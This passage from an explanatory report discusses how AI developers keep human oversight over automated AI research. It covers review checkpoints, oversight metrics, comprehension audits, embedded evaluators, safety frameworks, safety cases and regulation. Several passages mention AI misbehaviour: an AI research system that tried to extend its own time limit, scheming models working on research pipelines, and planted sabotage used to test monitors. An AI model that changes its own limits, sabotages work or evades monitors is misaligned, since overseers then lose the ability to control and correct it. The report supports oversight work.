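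In a training pipeline, unlike a web page, mistakes become much more serious as soon as a large run starts. It therefore makes sense to review early and again just before the run, even if this breaks the pattern of widening gaps between reviews.

### Does more guidance produce better research?

Liu and colleagues ran their system on ten machine-learning topics with different amounts of human involvement. They scored the papers from 1 to 10 and counted a score of 5 or higher as acceptance.

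| Where people took part | Interventions | Valid papers, out of 10 | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Six important decisions | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| The end of every phase | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance works better than either full autonomy or approval of every stage. They report acceptance rates of 87.5%, 25% and 50% respectively, but these leave out topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, targeted guidance beat approval of every stage by seven papers to five, which could easily be chance, although its average score was also higher. (The paper's text gives 19 and 29 interventions for these two arrangements, where its table gives 6 and 23.)

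The timing of human guidance also seemed to matter. With guidance only before the experiments, three of eight valid papers were accepted. With guidance only afterwards, three of six were accepted, because advice at that stage could not supply evidence missing from the experiments. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the idea that people need to check both the plan and the conclusions.

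Other studies suggest that guidance helps most when agents are stuck. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a guided run and an autonomous run on different topics both scored 7.0, while an autonomous run that stalled before producing results scored 3.0. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an expert's advice raised a stalled run's score on a mathematics exam from 23.33% to 26.67% in under two hours, while the same run without advice made no further progress. This gain comes from a single comparison and is equivalent to one more correct answer on a 30-question exam.

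*Pando* (2026) describes an agent that received 22 human inputs over 25.5 hours of research and made nine breakthroughs. None of the inputs pointed it to a breakthrough, though a suggestion to try radical approaches helped when it was stuck. People also had to tell it that one of its proposals would break the rules of the experiment. A correction like this may not raise a paper's score, so scores alone can't show whether a checkpoint is worth having.

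### A rule for choosing what to review

A developer can estimate the value of a review with a simple rule. Review a change when

chance of a defect × chance that the reviewer finds it × loss avoided > cost of the review.

Suppose a change to the training recipe has a 2% chance of containing a serious defect, a reviewer would find the defect 60% of the time, and finding it would save a $50,000 training run. The expected benefit of the review is 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600, so it is well worth doing if it costs $100.

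Now suppose that a change to the labels on an internal chart has the same chances, but a mistake would waste only $2,000 of staff time. The expected benefit is $24, so a $100 review would cost more than it saves. With these chances, the review pays for itself only if a mistake would cost more than about $8,300.

The loss that a human review avoids depends on what would happen later without it. If an automated test that uses little compute would catch the same defect an hour later, reviewing now saves only an hour's work. When more changes qualify for review under the rule than people have time to check, the team should start with those that offer the largest benefit per hour of reviewing.

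Reviews can also make one another less effective through approval fatigue, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models. If many minor reviews lowered the important review's chance of finding the training defect from 60% to 40%, that review would be worth $400 instead of $600. The cost of each minor review therefore includes part of that $200 loss.

Review is more valuable when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed, assuming that reviewing an action prevents all its harm. The share is (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), provided that this lies between 0 and 1, where *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed and *β* measures how strongly errors spread.

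For example, if a review costs $100, the expected harm is $30 and *β* is 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 70/90, or about 78%. The simple rule would leave every action unreviewed because $30 is less than $100. Reviewing the other 22% saves little here, since the average cost per action is about $73, compared with $75 for reviewing nothing. The saving grows if errors spread more strongly.

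### When the rule fails

The rule works best when a developer makes many similar decisions and can absorb occasional losses. It is a poor guide to irreversible harm, such as an agent leaking private data or the theft of a dangerous model. Suppose a developer values a catastrophe at $10 billion. The review is worth $6,000 if the chance of the defect is one in a million, but only $6 if it is one in a billion. Nobody can measure such small chances well enough to tell which is right, and the price put on the catastrophe is just as doubtful.

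It is safer to require approval for certain kinds of action regardless of the calculation's result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new, among others, while automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a checkpoint with no exceptions can become unsafe when waiting is worse than acting. For instance, starting a large run should require approval, but anyone on duty should be able to stop it immediately.

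An unknown defect rate makes the benefit of a review hard to estimate, even when the losses are ordinary. If the training change's chance of a defect could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the benefit of the review could be anywhere from $30 to $3,000. A team may be this uncertain when it uses a new model or takes on a new kind of task, because its past records no longer apply.

Random sampling can narrow the range of plausible defect rates. Suppose a person reviews 100 changes chosen at random and finds no defects. If 5% of changes were defective and the person caught 60% of the defects, a clean result would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But if the rate were 2%, a clean result would happen about 30% of the time, so the team can't rule that out. Sampling also gives people a chance to find faults in changes that looked too minor to review, like the few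 dozen lines in the boilerplate filter. Agents should not be able to tell in advance which changes a person will read.

### Making each checkpoint more useful

Tests hidden from the agents, like many of StrongDM's scenarios, help a person decide whether to accept a result. The person should use them sparingly, because each score reveals a little about the test. In the example with 200 useless variants, that means choosing one winner, using the fresh test on it once, and recording the result, good or bad.

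Agents also need to be kept away from the scoring. Liu and colleagues let experiment code read the scoring program but not change it. They also cut off the network while an experiment runs so the code can't download ready-made answers.

When records link each claim to its experiment, the person checking doesn't have to search for the evidence. This idea predates language models. Ding and colleagues describe early "robot scientists" for biology that logged their hypotheses and the origins of their results in machine-readable form, which made every claim auditable.

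Liu and colleagues' system keeps a register of every number its experiments produce, and rejects a paper if a number in its main results is missing from the register. When they removed this check, accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of the five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. Such a register can't show what a paper leaves out, so it should also list failed attempts. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, also records human decisions. In its case study, these included nine approvals at points where the research could have gone in different directions.

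Agents can also ask for human input when they are uncertain. Liu and colleagues' system can do this, and it learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it. This saves attention, but the risk is that if a tired researcher approves everything at some stage, the system will learn to stop asking there.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study agents that share one person's attention. It recommends that agents keep working on other things while they wait, and withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves. It also recommends coordinating questions centrally, so that one agent's minor question doesn't delay another's urgent one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which routine work continues and a person receives the difficult decisions together in the morning. It does not measure whether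 this saves attention or lets more defects through.

Limits on unattended running time protect against problems that agents don't recognise or report. If a person checks a run every 48 hours, a fault that starts at a random moment will continue for an average of 24 hours before the next check. Checking every eight hours reduces the average to four hours. The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, since The AI Scientist once tried to extend its own. It should also pause the run automatically if nobody checks it, or an agent could run all weekend because its supervisor forgot about it.

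### Can a dashboard help?

A good display could let people review more work in the same time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web and runs code.

The original display listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. People found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. In one task, they had to work out with the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

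The researchers then tried three shorter displays. People found the most errors with one that listed the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. In a research pipeline, a tidy diagram of planning, testing and review could likewise make a bad experiment look sound.

The final design showed the requirements alongside the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A developer that measured only review speed would have considered the design a clear success. The tasks were everyday questions rather than AI research, and the groups were small, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of which design to use.

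Pal and Mueller (2026) designed a dashboard for overseeing many research papers at once, described in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*. They tried it on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system, each reviewed by an AI tool. The dashboard groups papers by subject, shows which criticisms tend to occur together and tracks how they change over time. It also plots each paper's review score against its novelty, which it estimates from how rare the paper's keywords are. A researcher could use this plot to find unusual papers with high scores, or unusual ideas that, according to the AI review, the system had tested badly.

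This could reveal patterns that people would miss when reading papers one at a time. For example, low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons and too little statistical testing. But about three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores do little to separate them. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the AI-written papers and the AI-written reviews could compound each other. Experts in the field have not yet evaluated the dashboard, so nobody knows whether it would lead people to the papers that most need checking.

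### Rubber stamps and rivals

Checkpoints could turn into rubber stamps. *Atria Dawn* (2026) warns that human involvement could become a "placebo", and its data give some reason to worry. During the development of the AI system the paper describes, people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. But over four weeks, the typical number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5, so each choice rested on more work that nobody had inspected.

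Fewer checkpoints, with enough time for each, should reduce this risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the developer would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and adding deliberate friction at important moments. For example, a reviewer might have to write down the result they expect before seeing the agent's. These measures remove some of the reasons for careless approval but can't rule it out.

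The other objection is that checkpoints will slow a developer down while its rivals carry on. For large decisions, the delay can be modest. A two-day review before a 90-day training run adds about 2% to the total time, and the team can do some of the review while preparing the run. At smaller checkpoints, much of the delay may come from waiting for a reviewer, which better staffing can reduce. But if automated research ever shortened a 90-day cycle to two weeks, the same two-day review would add 14%, and the pressure to skip it would be much stronger.

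A developer whose review rule includes the cost of delay may still review too little. Suppose a review costs $100,000, mostly in lost time, and reduces expected losses by $80,000 for the developer and $200,000 for everyone else. The review is worth doing for society, but a developer that counts only its own losses will skip it, especially if it expects its rivals to skip theirs.

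## How can anyone test whether human oversight is real?

A careful approval and a careless one look the same in a company's records. Chan and colleagues propose measures that would help tell them apart, and Bodkin and colleagues have designed an examination in which researchers explain their work to an auditor. Outsiders can use these methods only if the company gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access, but the arrangements OpenAI announced in November 2026 mostly cover its models and automated checks, not what its staff understand.

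### Four measures of oversight

Of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, four most directly measure what people still do. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions. Each time a company launches a large training run, divides computing power among its teams or deploys a model, the people involved would report how they oversaw AI and what it contributed, such as options, analysis, a draft memo or a recommendation that people barely changed. The answers could show, for example, that a research lead who officially chose a project had picked from three options written by an agent. But researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and people may leave a recommendation unchanged either because it is excellent or because they didn't read it.

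Another measure is how researchers spend their time, which software could track by using AI to classify the activity on their screens as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents or reviewing their output. If agents' output doubled while researchers still spent a tenth of the week reviewing it, each piece of work would get half as much attention. The software can't distinguish close reading from leaving a file open, and it misses any thinking researchers do away from their screens. Staff may also object to being watched.

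A permission list sets out what agents may do and how much human approval each action needs. It might cover changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Companies have to settle these questions anyway when they give agents access, so compiling the list takes little extra work. It would show, for instance, whether an agent may start a medium-sized training run without approval. However, the list only records policy. In practice, managers may grant exceptions freely, and reviewers may spend two seconds on a required approval. Broad permissions may also be less worrying than they look if the agents are very reliable at the permitted tasks.

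Retrospectives would take the most effort. A company would draw a random sample of its agents' work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs. For each item, the company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, and how much AI helped the reviewer. It would also record any defects, how serious they were and when somebody found them. This could show which defects human review misses and how long they go unnoticed.

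It could also make useful reviews look harmful. In the earlier example, the team properly reviewed the 160 riskiest of 1,000 changes and found 70% of the serious faults in them.

| | Reviewed changes | Unreviewed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 160 | 840 |
| Serious faults at the start | 25 | 25 |
| Faults found in review | 17.5 | 0 |
| Faults remaining | 7.5 | 25 |
| Remaining faults per 100 changes | 4.7 | 3.0 |

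The reviewed changes still have more faults per 100 than the unreviewed ones, even though the reviewers removed most of the faults they could have found. A fair comparison needs changes of similar risk, or changes that the team assigns to review at random. Retrospectives also miss defects that nobody finds, so the count can fall either because the work has improved or because people have stopped looking. Most engineers will agree on whether code has a bug, but researchers may disagree for years about whether an analysis is flawed.

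Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company would instruct a model to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results in an isolated copy of the research environment, and then count how many attempts its oversight systems caught. This avoids the problem of undiscovered defects because the company planted the faults and knows how many there are. Bodkin and colleagues object that the exercise mainly tests automated monitors rather than people's understanding, though a company could presumably send some of the sabotaged work to its human reviewers too.

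Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Most of the measures also describe automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear too late to do much about it. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has said what value would be too high or too low. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their agents' work, but neither company has named a level at which it would slow down.

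### What a comprehension audit examines

Bodkin and colleagues address this last problem with a comprehension audit, because it produces a grade, and a failing grade stops the work. The auditors examine a "contribution", a unit of research that changes the company's products or beliefs and that a person or team is responsible for. It could be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. The boilerplate filter would count as one contribution, even if agents had built it through 300 pull requests.

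The auditors should ideally come from outside the company and know as much about the field as the company's researchers. They first learn the company's systems, as a new employee would. They then choose contributions at random, by importance, or because of warning signs in the records, such as people rarely questioning an agent's work or spending little time reviewing it. Without telling the team, they read the specification, code, results and record of decisions. If they decide to go ahead, they call a meeting at short notice so the team has little time to study.

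The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the contribution. For the filter, an auditor might ask why the rule discards pages on which 30% of the lines repeat, what else it removes, and how it treats a page with only one line. No one person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

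The required depth of understanding varies with the subject:

| Depth | What it covers | What the filter's team would need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team worked | Why the rule counts lines as it does, and why the team dropped rule nine |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | How large the gain was, how the team measured it, and any odd readings |
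| Limited | The inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field as a whole understands |

The team has to know what its filter discards, but not exactly how those pages would have changed the model's parameters. The last row makes this distinction because nobody fully understands why neural networks behave as they do.

A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap is in a less critical part or arose because somebody left. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining staff about two months to relearn a departed expert's work before they could continue building on it. A team fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part.

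After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution. The company must also pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use or testing, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A senior executive becomes responsible for the repair. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. A team that doesn't hold its meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it does. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in place during the appeal.

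Some audits should take place just before the checkpoints that control large training runs, because a halt would cost much less before a run than after it.

### A failure and a pass

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which Claude wrote and they edited. In one, a team of five has built a system that runs many training experiments, gives each resulting model a combined score, and sends the best one to other teams to use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the system, and a person reviewed every pull request. The team's lead explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, and the lead replies that the system leaves it out of the ranking.

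A colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in each missing score with the median of the completed experiments. A model could therefore win partly on scores for tests that were never run. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has already happened, so the team fails the audit. Its usual measures had all looked healthy, and the auditors found the gap only by asking a follow-up question.

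In the other case, a score moved by six points on one benchmark. An engineer ran the test again, got a normal result and reported that one. The engineer never found the cause and couldn't justify discarding the first result, but could explain what had happened and admitted the weakness when the auditors pressed. The auditors passed the team but recommended that it be more rigorous.

An honest account of a mistake can still pass, because the auditors are testing understanding. This gives staff less reason to hide mistakes. It also means that a pass is not evidence of good research, since a team can fully understand a bad experiment. The developer still needs people to review the experiment itself.

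### How many audits would be enough?

Suppose a fraction *p* of contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent audits all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 90% chance of finding a failure, auditors need *n* large enough that this probability is at most 10%.

If 5% of contributions would fail, the auditors need 45 audits (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099), because 44 fall just short (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.105). If 25% would fail, they need nine, because eight fall just short (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.1001). The table gives Bodkin and colleagues' figures, plus a row for a 2% failure rate calculated in the same way.

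| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal that a company's staff had widely lost track of their work, but would be much less likely to reveal a rare gap in their understanding. At two audits a week, the 114 needed for a 2% failure rate would take more than a year. The one contribution that nobody understands might also be the most dangerous. For rare failures, auditors have to rely on warning signs to decide where to look.

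If 22 random audits all pass, the true failure rate is probably below 10%, but it could easily be 5%. At a 5% failure rate, all 22 audits would pass about a third of the time (0.95²² ≈ 0.32).

These calculations also assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss one in five, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 4%, and they need 57 audits instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

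### An untried method

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI developer. Regulators test what people such as nuclear plant operators know, but those tests cover systems based on well-understood theory. Bodkin and colleagues accept that their grading rules are immature.

The proposed pilot would run at least 22 audits over about three months. Two full-time auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours on it (about 45 per audit) and the company would spend roughly 150, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. The auditors would grade each team independently before comparing notes, and their grades would count as reliable if they agreed at least 90% of the time. A failing grade would not stop any work during the pilot.

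If the pilot found no gaps, it would be hard to tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors couldn't recognise ignorance. One way to find out would be to include some people who had only read an agent's summary of the contribution, without telling the auditors which ones they were. If those people passed too, the examination would be too easy.

A team might also cram for the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors are supposed to look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. Cramming still leaves someone who understands the contribution. The greater problem is that it makes the sample unrepresentative. If a team studies only the work it expects to explain, the company's other work will look better understood than it is.

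Audits could also turn engineers into scapegoats for work they had no time to understand. Bodkin and colleagues make the whole team responsible for the answers, forbid managers from using a failure in performance reviews, and require the organisation to fix the failure. These rules would help, but they wouldn't stop colleagues from remembering who couldn't answer the question that halted a release. Much would depend on whether the company responded to a failure by giving the team more time for review.

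The most serious objection is that auditors may depend on the company they audit, either for money or continued access to its models. There are few frontier developers and few organisations qualified to audit them, so an auditor that offends one client may struggle to find another. A review board can watch for lenient grading. Having someone other than the company choose the auditor would be a stronger protection, but at present companies choose their own.

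### What outside evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access is close to what a comprehension audit would need.

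Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already do business together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but a damaging report could cost it much more than the evaluation contract. Anthropic accepts that there are no settled standards for access, reporting or funding, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

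On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI approves in advance |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a broader test of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement |
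| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four assessors are capable groups doing real investigations. Apollo and METR could help establish how much misbehaviour the automated monitors miss, which company figures don't show. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes checking how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None of them is assigned to test whether staff understand the research they approve, either.

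The assessors' access also falls short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. An engineer who approved something without understanding it is probably more likely to admit it to a colleague on Slack than to an assessor in an arranged interview. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

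Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the terms support much of its complaint. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that evaluators' access to code and infrastructure should ideally be comparable to an employee's.

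OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House accord from September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and thezvi interprets the omission as an apparent retreat. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangements make it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

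One of the better terms lets assessors disclose the limits of their own work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are simply unfavourable. Readers should therefore be able to see roughly where evidence is missing.

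A comprehension audit would need different terms. Its auditors choose a contribution without warning the team and can require particular people to attend, which would be difficult if the company decided whom they could meet. They would also need more time than Transluce has. In a six-week visit with two weeks of training, auditors working at the proposed pace could complete eight audits, which would be enough to detect only a severe loss of understanding.

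METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. Anthropic had disclosed how it ran its staff survey, so METR could judge that the survey was weak evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR later assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but not whether the model's behaviour followed its intended goals. Tom's Guide reports that METR worked without pay and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

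METR's eleven-week review in the autumn came closest to examining human oversight, since it included interviews with staff. It concluded that people remained in control, but this doesn't establish how well they understand what they control. Interviews can show that a research lead approved rule fourteen, but to demonstrate understanding, the lead would still have to explain what the rule discards without Claude's help.

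## What must developers keep in human hands?

The most specific commitments to keep people involved in AI research come from developers, who can rewrite them. Laws mostly cover finished products or require companies to publish their own safety rules. This leaves a gap, because agents help to build a model long before anyone outside the company can use it. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern models they use internally, had warned that a developer might unknowingly set a scheming model to work on its research pipeline, or even let it replace safety researchers.

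### Thresholds for automated research

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each capability calls for. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks also set conditions for halting development if the precautions fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI that improves AI.

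| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | Meet a set standard of security. |
| Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months. | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. |

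Neither threshold reserves any step of the research for people. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. People decide whether to halt, but agents could have chosen and run every experiment up to that point. A model that reaches the High threshold for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, but for self-improvement the framework lists only security controls.

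A critic's post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold would trigger too late. The faster pace of progress must last "several months" before the rule applies. The framework's example of that pace is four weeks per generation of models, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could produce six generations before the rule applied, compared with one at the 2024 pace. The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. A superhuman research scientist would trigger the rule sooner, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

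The post proposes halting when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer but hard to apply today. METR, which developed the measure, said in May 2026 that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours.

In their 2025 frameworks, the other two companies tied their thresholds to whole jobs. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, if a model reached these thresholds, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with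 misaligned goals, while Google DeepMind's safety councils would review and approve a response plan.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when the old pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, but outsiders can't count on it to do so. After the policy change, it delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with security incidents.

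In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun rewriting its framework.

### Safety cases

The most demanding promise about training concerns safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer has to explain why passing a set of tests means the system is safe enough, not just list the tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers can use safety cases for decisions about internal use as well as public release.

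Suppose a team wants to start a training run in which agents practise writing code. Its main claim is that the run won't damage anybody else's systems. The claim rests on three others, and each needs evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet. | An engineer tried to connect from inside the test environment this morning and failed. |
| If they did reach it, a monitor would notice. | The monitor caught 48 of 50 planted attempts. |
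| Staff would stop them in time. | In a drill at 3 a.m., the person on call stopped the run within 20 minutes. |

Setting out the argument this way shows where it is weak. A reader might ask whether the planted attempts resembled what a capable agent would try, or whether 20 minutes is fast enough. It also turns assumptions into claims that somebody has to check. Anthropic and its contractor both believed their security tests had no internet access, and a safety case would have required one of them to prove it. A safety case might have done less to prevent the Hugging Face attack, since it can only cover dangers the team has thought of, and few people would have listed a message board shared by 1,200 agents.

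OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It did not propose requiring full safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

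*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes several ways the accompanying guidelines let people stop a run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The leader in charge of the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

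These rules come closer than the thresholds to keeping a decision in human hands, because a run needs approval however capable the model is. The veto is particularly useful because one worried reviewer can block a run without persuading the others. But the reviewers all work for the company, and they may have to judge a case that agents helped write.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also built a central system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which agents generate output must now be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room can cut off a job's access to its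 model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and if Control Room fails, every job loses access.

This is a big change for OpenAI, which had called safety cases aspirational six weeks earlier. Either the company moved very fast, or many of the approved documents are much less detailed than an aircraft maker's safety cases. Outsiders would need to read some of them to know which.

### What the law covers

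The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it wasn't written for research pipelines. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify how much overseers must understand. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Decisions in those uses directly affect people who may have had no say in them, so the law requires a person who can notice a mistake and overrule the system. An agent that filters training text makes no such decision about anyone. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market.

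The duty doesn't yet apply even to the systems it covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and CIO Dive reports that a code of practice under those rules asks developers for technical documentation that EU officials can review.

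California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act comes closer to the research itself by requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, such as a model circumventing human oversight. OpenAI reads this requirement narrowly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with this law and the European code. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. A company could also comply with a disclosure rule while letting agents approve most of its research, as long as it truthfully said so.

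New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company supports the Californian and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315, and the independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill. He hopes states will agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. He also backed four Californian bills that were awaiting the governor's decision in September. One would create a process for choosing qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and another would register AI auditors and require them to be independent. The other two concern children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders.

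Congress had passed no national framework by 10 September 2026, when The Star published *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

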